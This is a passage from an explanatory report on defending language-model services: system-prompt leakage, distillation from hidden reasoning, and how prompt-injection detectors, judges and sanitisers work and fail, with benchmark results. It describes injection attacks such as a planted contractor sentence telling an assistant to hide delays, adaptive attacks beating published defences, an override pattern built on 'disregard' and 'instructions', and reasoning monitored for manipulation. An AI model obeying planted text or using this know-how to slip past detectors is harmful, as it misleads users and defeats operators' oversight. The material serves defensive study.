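Normal use also reveals some of a prompt's content, and a filter can't hide a rule that visibly affects the assistant's answers. If the housing association's assistant never names a contractor, however tenants phrase the question, they can reasonably guess that it has an instruction not to.

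Operators should therefore write system prompts assuming that users may read them. Suppose a developer puts the password for the repairs database in the prompt so that the housing association's assistant can look up repairs. Anyone who extracts the prompt then has the password. The developer should instead store the password in the operator's software. The model would send a lookup request to the software, which would check the tenant's identity and fetch only that tenant's records.

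The same applies to rules that limit what people can do. If the assistant may approve repairs costing up to £200, the software should enforce the limit and check that the work is needed. Otherwise, a tenant who learns the rule could describe a job as costing £199 to get the model to approve it. With these controls outside the model, a leaked prompt mainly reveals its wording.

Nayan and colleagues review several ways to protect a prompt whose wording a company regards as a commercial secret. An output filter can block replies that overlap with the prompt, but it may miss a reply that conveys the same rules in different words. Other researchers replace the prompt with a substitute that produces similar behaviour and reveals less, or convert the instructions into internal numbers that the model reads directly. Conversion requires access to the model's internals, which an operator using someone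 else's API normally doesn't have.

### Hidden reasoning

Hidden reasoning is valuable for training because it shows the method as well as the result. If a building has 80 windows and a crew repairs 12 a day for five days, 20 windows remain to be repaired. A student model trained only on the answer "20" gets no information about how the teacher model reached it, and many wrong methods would produce the same number. The working shows that the teacher multiplied 12 by 5 and subtracted the resulting 60 from 80, a method that also applies to other buildings.

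Ma and colleagues measured the difference with several small student models. On GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 57.7% after training on full reasoning but only 5.2% after training on final answers alone. A smaller Qwen model scored 74.9% and 6.1% under the same two conditions. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the Qwen model scored 44.2% and 10.4%.

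These comparisons probably exaggerate how much knowledge the reasoning contains, because a student trained on bare answers also learns to answer immediately, without working through the problem in writing. Such training can even damage a model that was already good at mathematics. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026), one student's score on a mathematics test fell from 71.2% to 61.0% after training on answers. Part of the benefit of training on the reasoning is therefore that the student learns, or continues, to write out its own.

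The amount of reasoning needed can be surprisingly small. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained an open model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from Google's Gemini API, which at that time returned the reasoning in full. Training took 26 minutes on 16 high-end chips. The trained model solved 15 of the 30 problems of AIME 2024, up from 8 before training. Gemini solved 18.

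The researchers collected the teacher's reasoning for about 59,000 questions, then selected the 1,000 examples that best combined quality, difficulty and variety. Training on a random 1,000 worked much worse, while training on all 59,000 gave little further improvement. Only about 54% of the selected answers were correct, so the student seems to have learned mainly from how the teacher worked. The student had already scored 84.0% on another mathematics test before this training, which may have brought out existing ability more than it added anything new.

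Other projects have used far more data. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) describes collections of 220,000, 1.4 million and 3.2 million examples. The largest contained several solutions for each of 540,000 problems, and the model trained on it won a mathematics competition for AI systems.

Students may learn to write long reasoning like their teachers' without learning when a problem calls for it. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compared the length of models' reasoning with the time people took on the same problems. For R1 the correlation was 0.64, so it generally wrote more when people took longer. Its students averaged 0.34, lower than the 0.53 of the models they had started from. The evidence is modest, because human response times are an indirect measure and the difference between teacher and students was only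 just statistically significant (*p* = 0.044). Such a student might waste computation on easy problems but still solve them.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced the company's first reasoning model, o1, says OpenAI withheld the model's reasoning for reasons that included competitive advantage, user experience and safety. OpenAI wanted to monitor the reasoning for signs of trouble, such as an attempt to manipulate the user. Training the model to make its reasoning polite or compliant could hide those signs, so OpenAI avoided doing so. The resulting text might contain material that OpenAI didn't want users to see, so it gave them a summary written by a model.

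Zhang and colleagues add that reasoning can reveal system prompts, safety policies and private information from the request, so withholding it protects the operator as well as the provider. But honest customers then pay for reasoning tokens they can't read and have less information to work with when an answer is wrong. OpenAI acknowledged that hiding o1's reasoning had disadvantages and said that it trained the model to include useful ideas from the reasoning in its answers.

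Showing only a summary of a model's reasoning makes distillation harder but doesn't fully prevent it. Zhang and colleagues found that a student model could still gain reasoning ability from what remained visible. Anthropic also looks for requests that try to make its models write out reasoning for use as training data.

Ma and colleagues propose having a second model rewrite the reasoning before users see it, so that the answer stays correct but a student model learns little from the text. Their 3-billion-parameter Llama student scored 8.6% on GSM8K after training on the rewritten version, compared with 57.7% after training on the original. They can also plant a hidden association in the text, which the provider can later test for in a suspected copy. These are laboratory results with small students, and an attacker who could recover the original reasoning from the rewritten text would undo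 much of the benefit.

The four targets differ most in how close the attacker gets to the weights themselves:

| Target | What the attacker gets | Rough number of queries | What providers have changed | How far the copy falls short of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | A different model that performs similarly on chosen tasks | Thousands for a narrow task, hundreds of thousands or more for broader skills | Closer account checks and monitoring for coordinated use | It has entirely different weights, is often weak outside the chosen tasks and may lack safeguards |
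| Parameters | The length of the hidden vector and the last layer | Millions for the length, up to an estimated 400 million for the layer | OpenAI and Google changed the API features involved | The weights are real but come from one layer, contain an unknown *d*-by-*d* matrix and can't run alone |
| System prompt | The operator's instructions, exactly or in other words | One or a few | Mostly filters and other additions, with no guarantee of secrecy | It contains no weights, though it may work with another model |
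| Hidden reasoning | Training material that shows how the model works through problems | About 59,000 for the 1,000 examples in *s1*, millions for the largest collections | Summaries in place of full reasoning | It contains no weights, and a student trained on it may imitate the steps without judging when they are needed |

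## How does an input detector decide what to block?

An input detector is a filter that reads one incoming text and passes it, blocks it or removes part of it before the main model responds. Operators who can't retrain a provider's model can still put a detector in front of it. The simplest detectors search for wording known from attacks. Others use a trained model to score the text, judge it, react to it or clean it.

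### Pattern rules and small classifiers

A pattern rule searches for particular wording. Programmers usually write it as a regular expression, a compact notation for describing text. A rule might match the word "disregard" whenever "instructions" follows within five words. Rules run almost instantly, and an engineer can see why one fired. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues let developers add their own rules to LlamaFirewall, an open-source security toolkit that Meta uses in production. Rules suit text planted on websites, most of which comes from a small number of templates. They can't match wording that their author didn't anticipate, such as the contractor's polite request to leave out the paragraph about delays.

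To build a classifier, developers collect attacks and harmless texts, label them, and train a small model to tell them apart. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, the current version of one widely used classifier, comes in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters, whereas most language models have billions. According to the *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* model card, the larger version takes about 92 milliseconds to process 512 tokens on a data-centre chip, and the smaller one takes about 19.

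A classifier gives each text a score, typically between 0 and 1, that estimates how likely the text is to be an attack. The operator chooses a threshold, and the software flags any text that scores above it. The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of attacks that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate, so an operator who wants to catch more attacks usually has to block more harmless texts too.

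A true positive rate therefore means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold. On Meta's private English test of jailbreak detection, the larger Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.5% of attacks at a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless texts. Its predecessor caught only 21.2% at the same false positive rate. The two versions look much closer when compared by area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. The AUC was 0.998 for the new version and 0.987 for the old one. The old version usually scored attacks higher than harmless texts, but enough harmless texts had very high scores that keeping the false positive rate to 1% required a threshold that missed most attacks.

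Small changes to a threshold often have little effect, because scores tend to cluster near the ends of the scale. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, used a threshold of 0.5 for Prompt Guard 2 because its scores are mostly below 0.2 or above 0.8. Nayan and colleagues used a threshold of 0.8 for their classifier, which detects attempts to extract system prompts. Harmless queries typically scored between 0.05 and 0.40. An attack that scores 0.1 would get through at any threshold an operator is likely to choose.

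The definition of an attack affects what a detector blocks at least as much as the threshold does. Prompt Guard 2 labels a text malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not the text is harmful or likely to work. The first version also had a label for text that might cause a model to follow an instruction unintentionally, but Meta dropped it as too broad to be useful. The contractor's sentence doesn't mention earlier instructions, so it probably falls outside the new definition.

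### Judges and known-answer tests

A general language model can also act as a judge. The operator gives it the text and written criteria, and asks whether the text contains an injection. Editing the criteria is much quicker than retraining a classifier, and LlamaFirewall accepts custom checks written this way. In PromptArmor, the judge also copies out the planted text so that ordinary software can find and delete it.

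A judge is more useful if it is given the user's task. *AgentWatcher* (2026) has its judge treat any work beyond that task as a sign of injection and report planted text even when the main model ignored it. Such a judge could flag an attempt to forward messages when the user asked only for an inbox summary. However, a judge that examines the response can act only after the main model has produced it. Judging also adds a model call to each request. The judge is itself a language model reading the attacker's text, so David C's argument that such models are inherently confusable applies to it too.

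A known-answer test uses a model's susceptibility to injected instructions to detect them. The software generates a random secret key and asks a detection model to repeat it and ignore the text that follows, which is the retrieved document. If the reply contains the key, the software treats the document as clean. If it doesn't, the software assumes that an instruction in the document displaced the original task.

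Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) found in *DataSentinel* that ordinary models weren't reliable enough for this. On some tasks the test flagged up to 10% of clean documents, and it missed up to 21% of attacks that a program had optimised. They therefore trained the detection model to be easier to distract, while still repeating the key when a document was clean. They alternated between using a program to make simulated injections better at escaping detection while still affecting the main model, and updating the detector to catch them. In their own tests, the finished detector had a false positive rate close to zero and missed at most 7% of attacks from existing methods.

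The test checks for a change of task, and Liu's team acknowledge that it works less well when the planted text sets the same task as the user. For example, an attacker might distort the data the main model is summarising. The contractor's sentence is close to this case because the tenant still receives a summary.

### DataFilter and other sanitisers

A sanitiser removes suspect text and passes on the rest, so the user can still get an answer from a document that contains an attack. Wang and colleagues' DataFilter is an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama model, trained to copy its input without the injections. It takes the user's instruction and the untrusted data, and outputs a cleaned version of the data for the main model. Given the tenant's request and the contractor's report, it should return the report without the sentence about leaving out the delays.

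DataFilter uses the user's instruction to decide which parts of the data are relevant. Deleting every command would be simpler, but many harmless documents contain commands. Wang's team give the example of an email with a to-do list, which an assistant needs to answer questions about the week ahead. When they trained a filter without showing it the user's instruction, it stopped every attack in one benchmark but also deleted many harmless commands.

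The team trained it on about 19,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions with accompanying text. Each example appeared once unchanged and three times with an instruction from another example inserted, in one of three simple attack styles. They placed the inserted text at the start in 20% of cases, at the end in 20% and at a random point between in the other 60%. Training reduced this quantity:

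loss = − log P(clean data | user's instruction, received data)

The loss is small when the filter assigns high probability to the exact original text. The filter learns to leave clean data alone from the unchanged examples, and to remove only what the team inserted from the altered ones.

After deleting an injection, early versions of the filter sometimes invented a continuation of the document, because language models learn to complete text. The team fixed this by shortening or removing the original text in 35% of the altered examples, which taught the filter to stop where its input stopped. Other outputs repeated endlessly, so the team added a special token to mark the end of the cleaned data. Tools often return JSON, a structured format that a filter can easily break, so the software separates the fields, filters each one and reassembles the structure.

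Wang and colleagues tested DataFilter on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out tasks using several tools. Without a defence, the strongest of four fixed attacks succeeded 42.5% of the time against an agent running on GPT-4o. With DataFilter, its success rate fell to 0.0%, and none of the other three exceeded 1.2%. With no attack, the agent completed 79.4% of its tasks with the filter and 81.4% without it. The team estimated that filtering added less than 0.6 seconds and $0.0005 per task.

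These results depend on fairly short user instructions, because DataFilter works poorly when the user's message is very long. A developer may therefore have to extract the actual request first. DataFilter also protects much less well against an attacker who adapts to it. In a worst-case test, an attack program that took the defence into account succeeded 83% of the time.

*PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead locates suspect text in long documents using attention weights, which indicate how much a model drew on each part of its input. It tells a small open model to follow any instructions in the document and produce a single token, then removes runs of tokens with high weights. An instruction that strongly influences models should therefore be easier to find. The method takes about 1.8 seconds for a document of several thousand tokens. It assumes that documents don't normally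 contain instructions, so a genuine to-do list could cause problems here too.

A sanitiser's mistakes are harder to notice than a detector's. When a detector wrongly blocks a report, the tenant sees a refusal and can complain. But suppose the report tells residents to stay off a balcony until its railing is repaired, and a sanitiser mistakes this warning for a planted command and deletes it. The summary will still read fluently without the warning, just as it would if the contractor's attack had worked.

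### Where the detector sits

Instructions are normal in a user's message but less expected in a document, so the two need different checks. Microsoft's Prompt Shields, available through its Foundry platform, checks user prompts and documents separately. The prompt check scans user input, while the document check scans both user input and tool responses, because a document can arrive in either.

Some designs work in only one of these places. A known-answer test is useless on ordinary user messages, since almost any legitimate request could keep the model from returning the secret key. DataFilter treats the user's instruction as trusted and cleans only the accompanying data, so it doesn't protect against an attacker who is the user.

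| What the detector reads | Suitable designs | What it can't see from there |
|---|---|---|
| User text | Rules, classifiers, judges | Instructions in documents that the software retrieves later |
| Retrieved content | All of the designs above | Whether the author had any authority over the task, and what the user asked for unless the software passes it on |
| Tool results | All of the designs above, if a sanitiser keeps the data format intact | Who originally wrote the text, and what the agent will do after reading it |

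A detector that reads one text at a time also can't see related requests, whether from the same account or from others.

A detector may process only part of a document at a time. Prompt Guard 2 accepts at most 512 tokens, so Meta recommends splitting longer inputs into segments and scanning them in parallel. The model then classifies each segment without the rest of the document, and every extra segment adds another chance of a false alarm. A 10,000-token building report makes about 20 segments. If each clean segment has an independent 1% chance of being flagged, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The segments of a real report are not independent, so the true figure could be lower, but the false positive rate per document can still be much higher than the rate per segment.

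### Why most alarms can be false

A detector with good error rates can still produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks. A detector with a true positive rate of 95% flags 95 of the attacks. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or 0.94%, are for real attacks.

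The general formula, where *p* is the share of requests that are attacks, TPR is the true positive rate and FPR is the false positive rate, is:

share of alarms that are real = (*p* × TPR) / (*p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR)

Reducing the false positive rate has a large effect, as the same service shows:

| False positive rate | Attacks flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
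|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | About 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 95 | About 100 | 49% |

Raising the true positive rate to 100% while keeping the false positive rate at 1% would increase the share of alarms that are real only from 0.94% to 0.99%. The number of attacks matters much more. If 10,000 of the million requests were attacks, the original detector would flag 9,500 of them and 9,900 harmless requests, so almost half the alarms would be real. To work out how trustworthy an alarm is, an operator therefore needs both the detector's published error rates and an estimate of how common attacks are in their own traffic.

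Overall accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct, is even less informative when one outcome is rare. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) uses data from a public challenge in which people attacked an email assistant. Only 0.814% of the submissions in the first phase and 0.337% in the second achieved the attacker's full aim. A program that always predicted failure would be more than 99% accurate but would identify no successful attacks.

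A detector can be useful even when most of its alarms are false, but the operator should limit what each alarm triggers. At a false positive rate of 1%, staff would have to read about 106 flagged requests to find one attack. Automatic blocking would avoid that work but refuse nearly 10,000 harmless requests. A false alarm does much less harm if it only makes an agent ask the user to confirm before sending an email. Microsoft lets operators choose between blocking a request and annotating it, which records the detection and lets the request continue.

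A second detector could also check the first one's alarms. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent, the two would both flag about 90 attacks and 100 harmless requests, so nearly half of the remaining alarms would be real. In practice, two detectors trained on similar examples are likely to make many of the same mistakes.

### Why detectors block harmless text

Many of those mistakes come from particular words. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) describes a programmer's question about whether it's safe to ignore a warning in some code. A leading classifier of the time labeled the question an attack because it gave too much weight to the word "ignore". During training, the classifier had learned to use the word as a shortcut for identifying attacks, because "ignore" appears far more often in them than in ordinary requests.

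To measure this over-blocking, Li and Liu compared word frequencies in collections of attacks and harmless texts, then had a language model and three people with security expertise remove words that weren't typical of attacks. They had the same model write harmless sentences containing the remaining "trigger words" and checked the sentences by hand. The resulting test, NotInject, has 339 sentences, a third each with one, two and three trigger words. None of the open-source classifiers they tested passed more than 60% of the sentences, where random guessing would pass 50%.

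Li and Liu also located the shortcuts without training on NotInject. They gave their own classifier every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the classifier flagged revealed a bias. They then generated 1,000 harmless texts containing combinations of those tokens and added these texts to its training data. The improved classifier averaged over 83% accuracy across attacks, ordinary texts and the NotInject sentences.

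Newer detectors do better, but some still have the problem. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Granite's false positive rate rose from 1.77% on sentences with one trigger word to 10.62% on sentences with three, while Qwen3Guard's rose from zero to 3.54%. Two other detectors flagged none of the sentences, but a detector that never flags anything would also get this perfect score, so the test doesn't show whether they catch attacks.

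Changing the type of harmless text can have a much larger effect on the false positive rate. DataSentinel's rate was close to zero in its creators' tests, which used standard language tasks such as summarising text and detecting spam. When Wang and colleagues added it to the AgentDojo agent, the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack fell from 81.4% to 36.6%, which they attribute to false positives. Prompt Guard 2 reduced the share to 71.1%. An agent may read many tool results during one task, and a single false alarm can stop the task.

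People who work with instructions or security are especially likely to have legitimate requests blocked. A teacher may upload an exam paper full of commands, or a security analyst may paste in a suspicious email that contains a real attack and ask what it does. Microsoft suggests annotating inputs instead of blocking them when false positives are a problem, and considering exempting trusted sources from document scanning. However, an exemption also lets through anything an attacker places in a trusted source, as in a stored injection. Meta recommends training the detector further on the operator's own type of text, which reduces false positives but requires suitable examples.

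### What detectors make of extraction queries

An input detector that looks for attempts to override the operator's instructions can catch some attempts to extract a system prompt, because these may include an explicit override. It has little to detect in queries that simply ask about the assistant's guidelines, as a confused customer might. In tests by Nayan and colleagues, Prompt Guard 2 flagged over 90% of the queries in two collections of system-prompt extraction attacks, but only about 35% in a collection written by a program trained to extract private information.

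Attempts to extract a model's parameters are even less visible in the text. The attack by Carlini's team relied on optional API features, which a caller sets separately from the prompt, so a detector that scores only the prompt never receives those settings.

Distillation queries usually look like ordinary work. Anthropic published an approximation of a prompt from one of the campaigns it detected. In it, the user asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. Anthropic says such a prompt "may seem benign on its own", and an honest customer could write the same one. Any detector that reads only the text would give both copies the same score, so a threshold low enough to block the attacker would block the customer too. Anthropic identified the campaigns from the volume, repetition and coordination of requests across many accounts.

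## How much do input detectors catch?

The share of injections a detector catches can vary widely between benchmarks. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared fifteen open detectors, setting each one's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless texts. One detector, PIGuard, caught 95.1% of the injections in one benchmark and 2.1% in another.

### Tests on unfamiliar data

Liu studied how detectors behave inside an agent, where they read tool results such as calendar entries and lists of payments. The tool results came from two benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, the second of which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Both include the correct tool calls for each task, so Liu could run those calls without a language model and be certain that the results contained no attack. Liu then planted published attacks, repeated the calls and labelled any result that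 had changed as injected. A third benchmark, BIPIA, places attacks in emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

The table shows seven of the detectors and one general language model used as a judge. The second column uses each detector's default threshold and counts a task as blocked if the detector flags any of the task's harmless tool results. The other columns use the 1% threshold.

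| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo tasks blocked | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Sheltron | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
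| ProtectAI v2 | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as a judge | Not reported | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

Even Horizon-Labs, which led both agent benchmarks, missed more than one in six AgentDojo attacks and most of BIPIA's. The detectors' ranking also changed from test to test. Liu measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. When detectors were ranked by the share of attacks they caught, τ was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks. When they were ranked by false positives, τ between the agent benchmarks was 0.67. An operator can therefore use someone else's test to learn which detectors block too much, but not to predict reliably which ones will catch attacks on its own product.

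The detectors' training data explains much of this. PIGuard was trained on 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, but not on the attacks in Liu's main BIPIA test. Its training data also included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the tool results containing those 53 attacks and 55.8% of those containing the other nine, so training on an attack's wording didn't help when the surrounding text was new. Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks in the Horizon-Labs training data, but it included other injections planted in documents and tool results.

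PIGuard gave the same scores as Li and Liu's InjecGuard on every text in the comparison. PIGuard was designed to reduce false alarms caused by words like "ignore", yet it gave a score of 1.00 to a banking tool's confirmation of a password update. The confirmation is a short piece of structured data with no instruction in it, and PIGuard was trained mostly on other kinds of text. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo results, PIGuard's false positive rate at its default threshold fell from 20.0% to 6.7%.

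These percentages are less precise than they look. Liu chose each 1% threshold using the same harmless texts used to measure it, which favours the detectors. The AgentDojo test had only 585 of these texts, so its threshold depended on the six or so with the highest scores.

Training on more collections of attacks reduces the problem but does not remove it. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, assembled 18 datasets with 105,000 texts and trained classifiers on the internal activations of language models, the numbers a model computes while reading. When the training and test texts came from the same datasets, the classifier for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin left out each dataset in turn and tested on it, the AUC fell to 0.912. Another classifier identified a text's source dataset 96.6% of the time. If a dataset contains only attacks, a detector can label all of it correctly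 by recognising its format, which does not help it detect attacks in traffic from other sources.

An AUC of 0.912 does not guarantee that a detector will catch most attacks when few false positives are allowed. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) found that some detectors with reasonable ranking scores caught far fewer attacks under a strict false positive limit. In Fomin's test, when each detector flagged 0.4% of harmless texts, the new classifier caught 20.5% of indirect injections and Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3%.

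The larger Prompt Guard 2 now has results from several independent tests, which can be set beside Meta's own:

| Test of Prompt Guard 2 | Harmless texts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's private English jailbreak test | 1% | 97.5% |
| AgentDojo, in Liu's comparison | 1% | 69.4% |
| τ-bench, in the same comparison | 1% | 57.9% |
| Indirect injections, in Fomin's collection | 0.4% | 37.3% |
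| BIPIA, in Liu's comparison | 1% | 10.4% |

Meta's narrow definition of an attack explains part of the decline, since AgentDojo's attacks resemble explicit overrides and many of BIPIA's don't. On *WAInjectBench* (2025), a benchmark for web-browsing agents, detectors also generally caught attacks with explicit instructions and did badly on those without them. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports a similar weakness in pattern rules, which caught only 35–45% of subtle indirect injections in three benchmarks not used to design the rules.

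Detection rates also depend on what the attacker wants. Some BIPIA attacks ask the model to do a harmless but unrelated task, and no detector or judge except PIGuard caught more than 39% of these. The contractor's sentence in the building report is closer to another BIPIA group, in which planted text changes how the model carries out the user's own request. Sheltron caught 87% of that group, while a judge based on the Qwen model caught 1%. Liu had asked the judge about unrequested actions, a description that hardly fits omitting a paragraph.

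A judge's results can change greatly with its instructions. Fomin gave one model four versions of the judging instructions, and the share of indirect injections it caught ranged from 11% to 93%. With the version that caught 93%, the model also flagged 18.9% of harmless texts, including 91.1% of BIPIA's harmless emails.

*WAInjectBench* found that running several detectors and blocking whatever any of them flags catches more attacks than using one alone. However, the detectors tended to raise false alarms on different texts, so the combined false positive rate was nearly the sum of the individual rates.

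### Harmless text that resembles an attack

People who write about security use many of the same words that appear in attacks. For *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) collected 872 prompts about security from public sets of questions and conversations, choosing them by topic rather than by whether a detector had flagged them. They added 600 harmless prompts written to be difficult, such as security lessons and technical documentation. A second person checked a sample of 200 without seeing the first person's labels, and the two disagreed about one.

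The researchers then trained three detectors of their own. The best had an F1 score of 0.988 out of 1 on ordinary test data. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real. The same detector flagged 31% of the 872 public prompts and 48% of the specially written ones.

Shire and Kim trained each design five times and tried every threshold, but none kept F1 at 0.95 or higher while flagging no more than 10% of the public prompts. The best detector's lowest average flag rate was 22.6%. In one run, about 32% of all the difficult prompts scored above 0.9, so the detector misclassified them with high confidence.

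More training examples helped only with similar prompts. When Shire and Kim added difficult harmless prompts to the training data, false alarms almost disappeared on the specially written test prompts but remained common on the public ones. They didn't try training on examples from the same public sources, which might work better.

Detectors made by others had the same difficulty at their default thresholds:

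| Detector in Shire and Kim's test | Attacks caught | Harmless look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-PI | 94.4% | 80.4% |
| ProtectAI | 85.8% | 21.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 36.9% | 15.2% |
| Simple keyword rules | 3.5% | 22.9% |

The keyword rules flagged harmless discussions of security far more often than they flagged attacks. These figures would badly overestimate false alarms on a recipe website, where few people discuss system prompts. They are more relevant to a programmers' helpdesk or a security software company.

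### Why a fixed test overstates protection

In a benchmark, each attack gets one attempt and nobody learns from the result. A real attacker can try many texts and keep one that works, so even if each attempt has a small chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds grows with the number of attempts, as in the repeated attempts against Opus 4.5.

Repeating an attack affects the detector and the model differently. Most detectors give identical text an identical score, so resending a blocked text achieves nothing, and a text that passes once will keep passing wherever operators use that detector with the same settings. An injected email that passes the detector for one inbox would therefore pass it for a thousand. Models usually generate text with some randomness, so they may ignore an instruction once and follow it the next time. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026)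 measured this with a small open model that followed a planted instruction about half the time. Sending the same text ten times gave a 93.6% chance of at least one success.

The operator may also never see an attacker's failed attempts, because anyone can download most of the detectors Liu compared and run them privately, without the operator's rate limits or logs.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. All 12 failed, most with attack success rates above 90%, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues argue that public collections of attacks are small, that developers often build defences around them, and that new attacks will differ from the old ones. *AttriGuard* (2026) found a milder form of this weakness even when attackers did not adapt. Defences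 that stopped the most familiar attack templates often failed against other published ones.

The 90% figure comes from tests in which Nasr's team deliberately assumed attackers with plenty of computing power and, in many cases, gave them feedback from the defence. Those assumptions are sensible for deciding whether a defence is robust, but they make the figure unsuitable as a forecast for an ordinary service. Someone who plants text on a web page and waits for agents to read it has fewer resources and learns much less from each failure. The figure does mean that an operator shouldn't treat a near-zero score on a public benchmark as an estimate of what a determined attacker would achieve.

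### Is there a limit in principle?

Better training might improve all of these results, so some researchers have asked whether a perfect filter is possible. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) consider a filter that must decide from a text's meaning whether it is permissible. If the text is a computer program, its meaning includes what the program does. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given kind of behaviour. A filter that had to do this would therefore sometimes be wrong or never finish.

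The theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory. Real services limit the length of inputs and outputs, and Glukhov's team acknowledge that the result does not technically apply to such services. They point to malware detection as evidence that judging programs is hard in practice too. That comparison also supports using filters, since companies still run antivirus software even though it can't recognise every malicious program.

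The paper's second result does cover texts of limited length, but applies only to outputs. It assumes a model can rewrite its answer using any reversible rule the user supplies, and that the filter doesn't know which rules the user can reverse. It also counts a text as forbidden if the reader can turn it back into forbidden content. Under these assumptions, any output might be a forbidden text in disguise, so a filter that allows no mistakes must block everything or nothing.

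A deployed service can avoid some of these conditions. The provider normally sees both the request and the answer, and the request may contain the rule. Models also make mistakes when they apply complicated rules, although Glukhov and colleagues note that letting them run code reduces this limitation. Most importantly, no provider needs a filter that is never wrong. The proof rules out a perfect filter, but it doesn't establish how many attacks a filter with a tolerable error rate would miss. Glukhov and colleagues also say that they have not proved an equivalent impossibility for filtering inputs.

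*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) considers an input filter that runs much faster than the model it protects, has no access to the model's weights or internal workings, and must let ordinary prompts through. The paper also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic puzzles that seal a message quickly but take a chosen amount of computation to open.

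Their main theorem states that, for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts that no such filter can tell from the harmless ones. Only the model has time to open the puzzle. A second theorem covers outputs and applies even to filters with more computing power than the model. Here the harm itself is hard to recognise, as it might be in a long business plan that quietly disadvantages certain customers.

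The difference in computing power is realistic. The larger Prompt Guard 2 is a tiny fraction of the size of the models it usually protects, and a filter that needed as much computation as the model would double the computation for every request. The model in the theorem is much less realistic, because Ball's team built it for the proof and concede that it may behave in a contrived way. They reply that flaws that first looked artificial have led to real attacks, including the theft of over $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network in 2016. This is a good reason not to promise perfect filtering, but it doesn't show that today's commercial models resemble the one in the proof.

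The theorem assumes that a filter can inspect only text, which is true for an operator that buys access through an API. The provider, however, runs the model and can read its activations, as Fomin's classifiers do. A detector that reads activations uses the model's own computation, so it doesn't have to interpret the prompt from scratch with a fraction of the resources. Ball and colleagues' conclusion is about filters outside the model, so it doesn't rule out this kind of detector.

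A wrapper is a program that checks or alters an input before the model receives it. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves that, under its mathematical assumptions, every wrapper leaves some inputs exactly on the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. If behaviour at the boundary is benign, the theorem is, in the paper's words, "true but harmless".

All these theorems concern the worst case. They establish that some failure must exist under certain conditions, but not how often a customer would encounter one or how long an attacker would need to find it. An operator has to estimate both by testing.

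### What filters still achieve

An imperfect filter is worth having against attackers who don't try very hard. A detector that recognises a common template for planted web instructions can stop thousands of copies. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are easy to deploy and can block unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. An attacker who has to write something new spends more time, and any attempts against the live service leave records that an investigator can use.

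Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers provide the best evidence of how much harder a filter can make an attack. They protect against jailbreaks, not prompt injection, and were tested only on requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic writes a "constitution" describing what is forbidden in that area, generates artificial examples from it and trains classifiers on them. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, participants in a public test of the first version found one universal jailbreak, a method that works across many forbidden questions. That version increased computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

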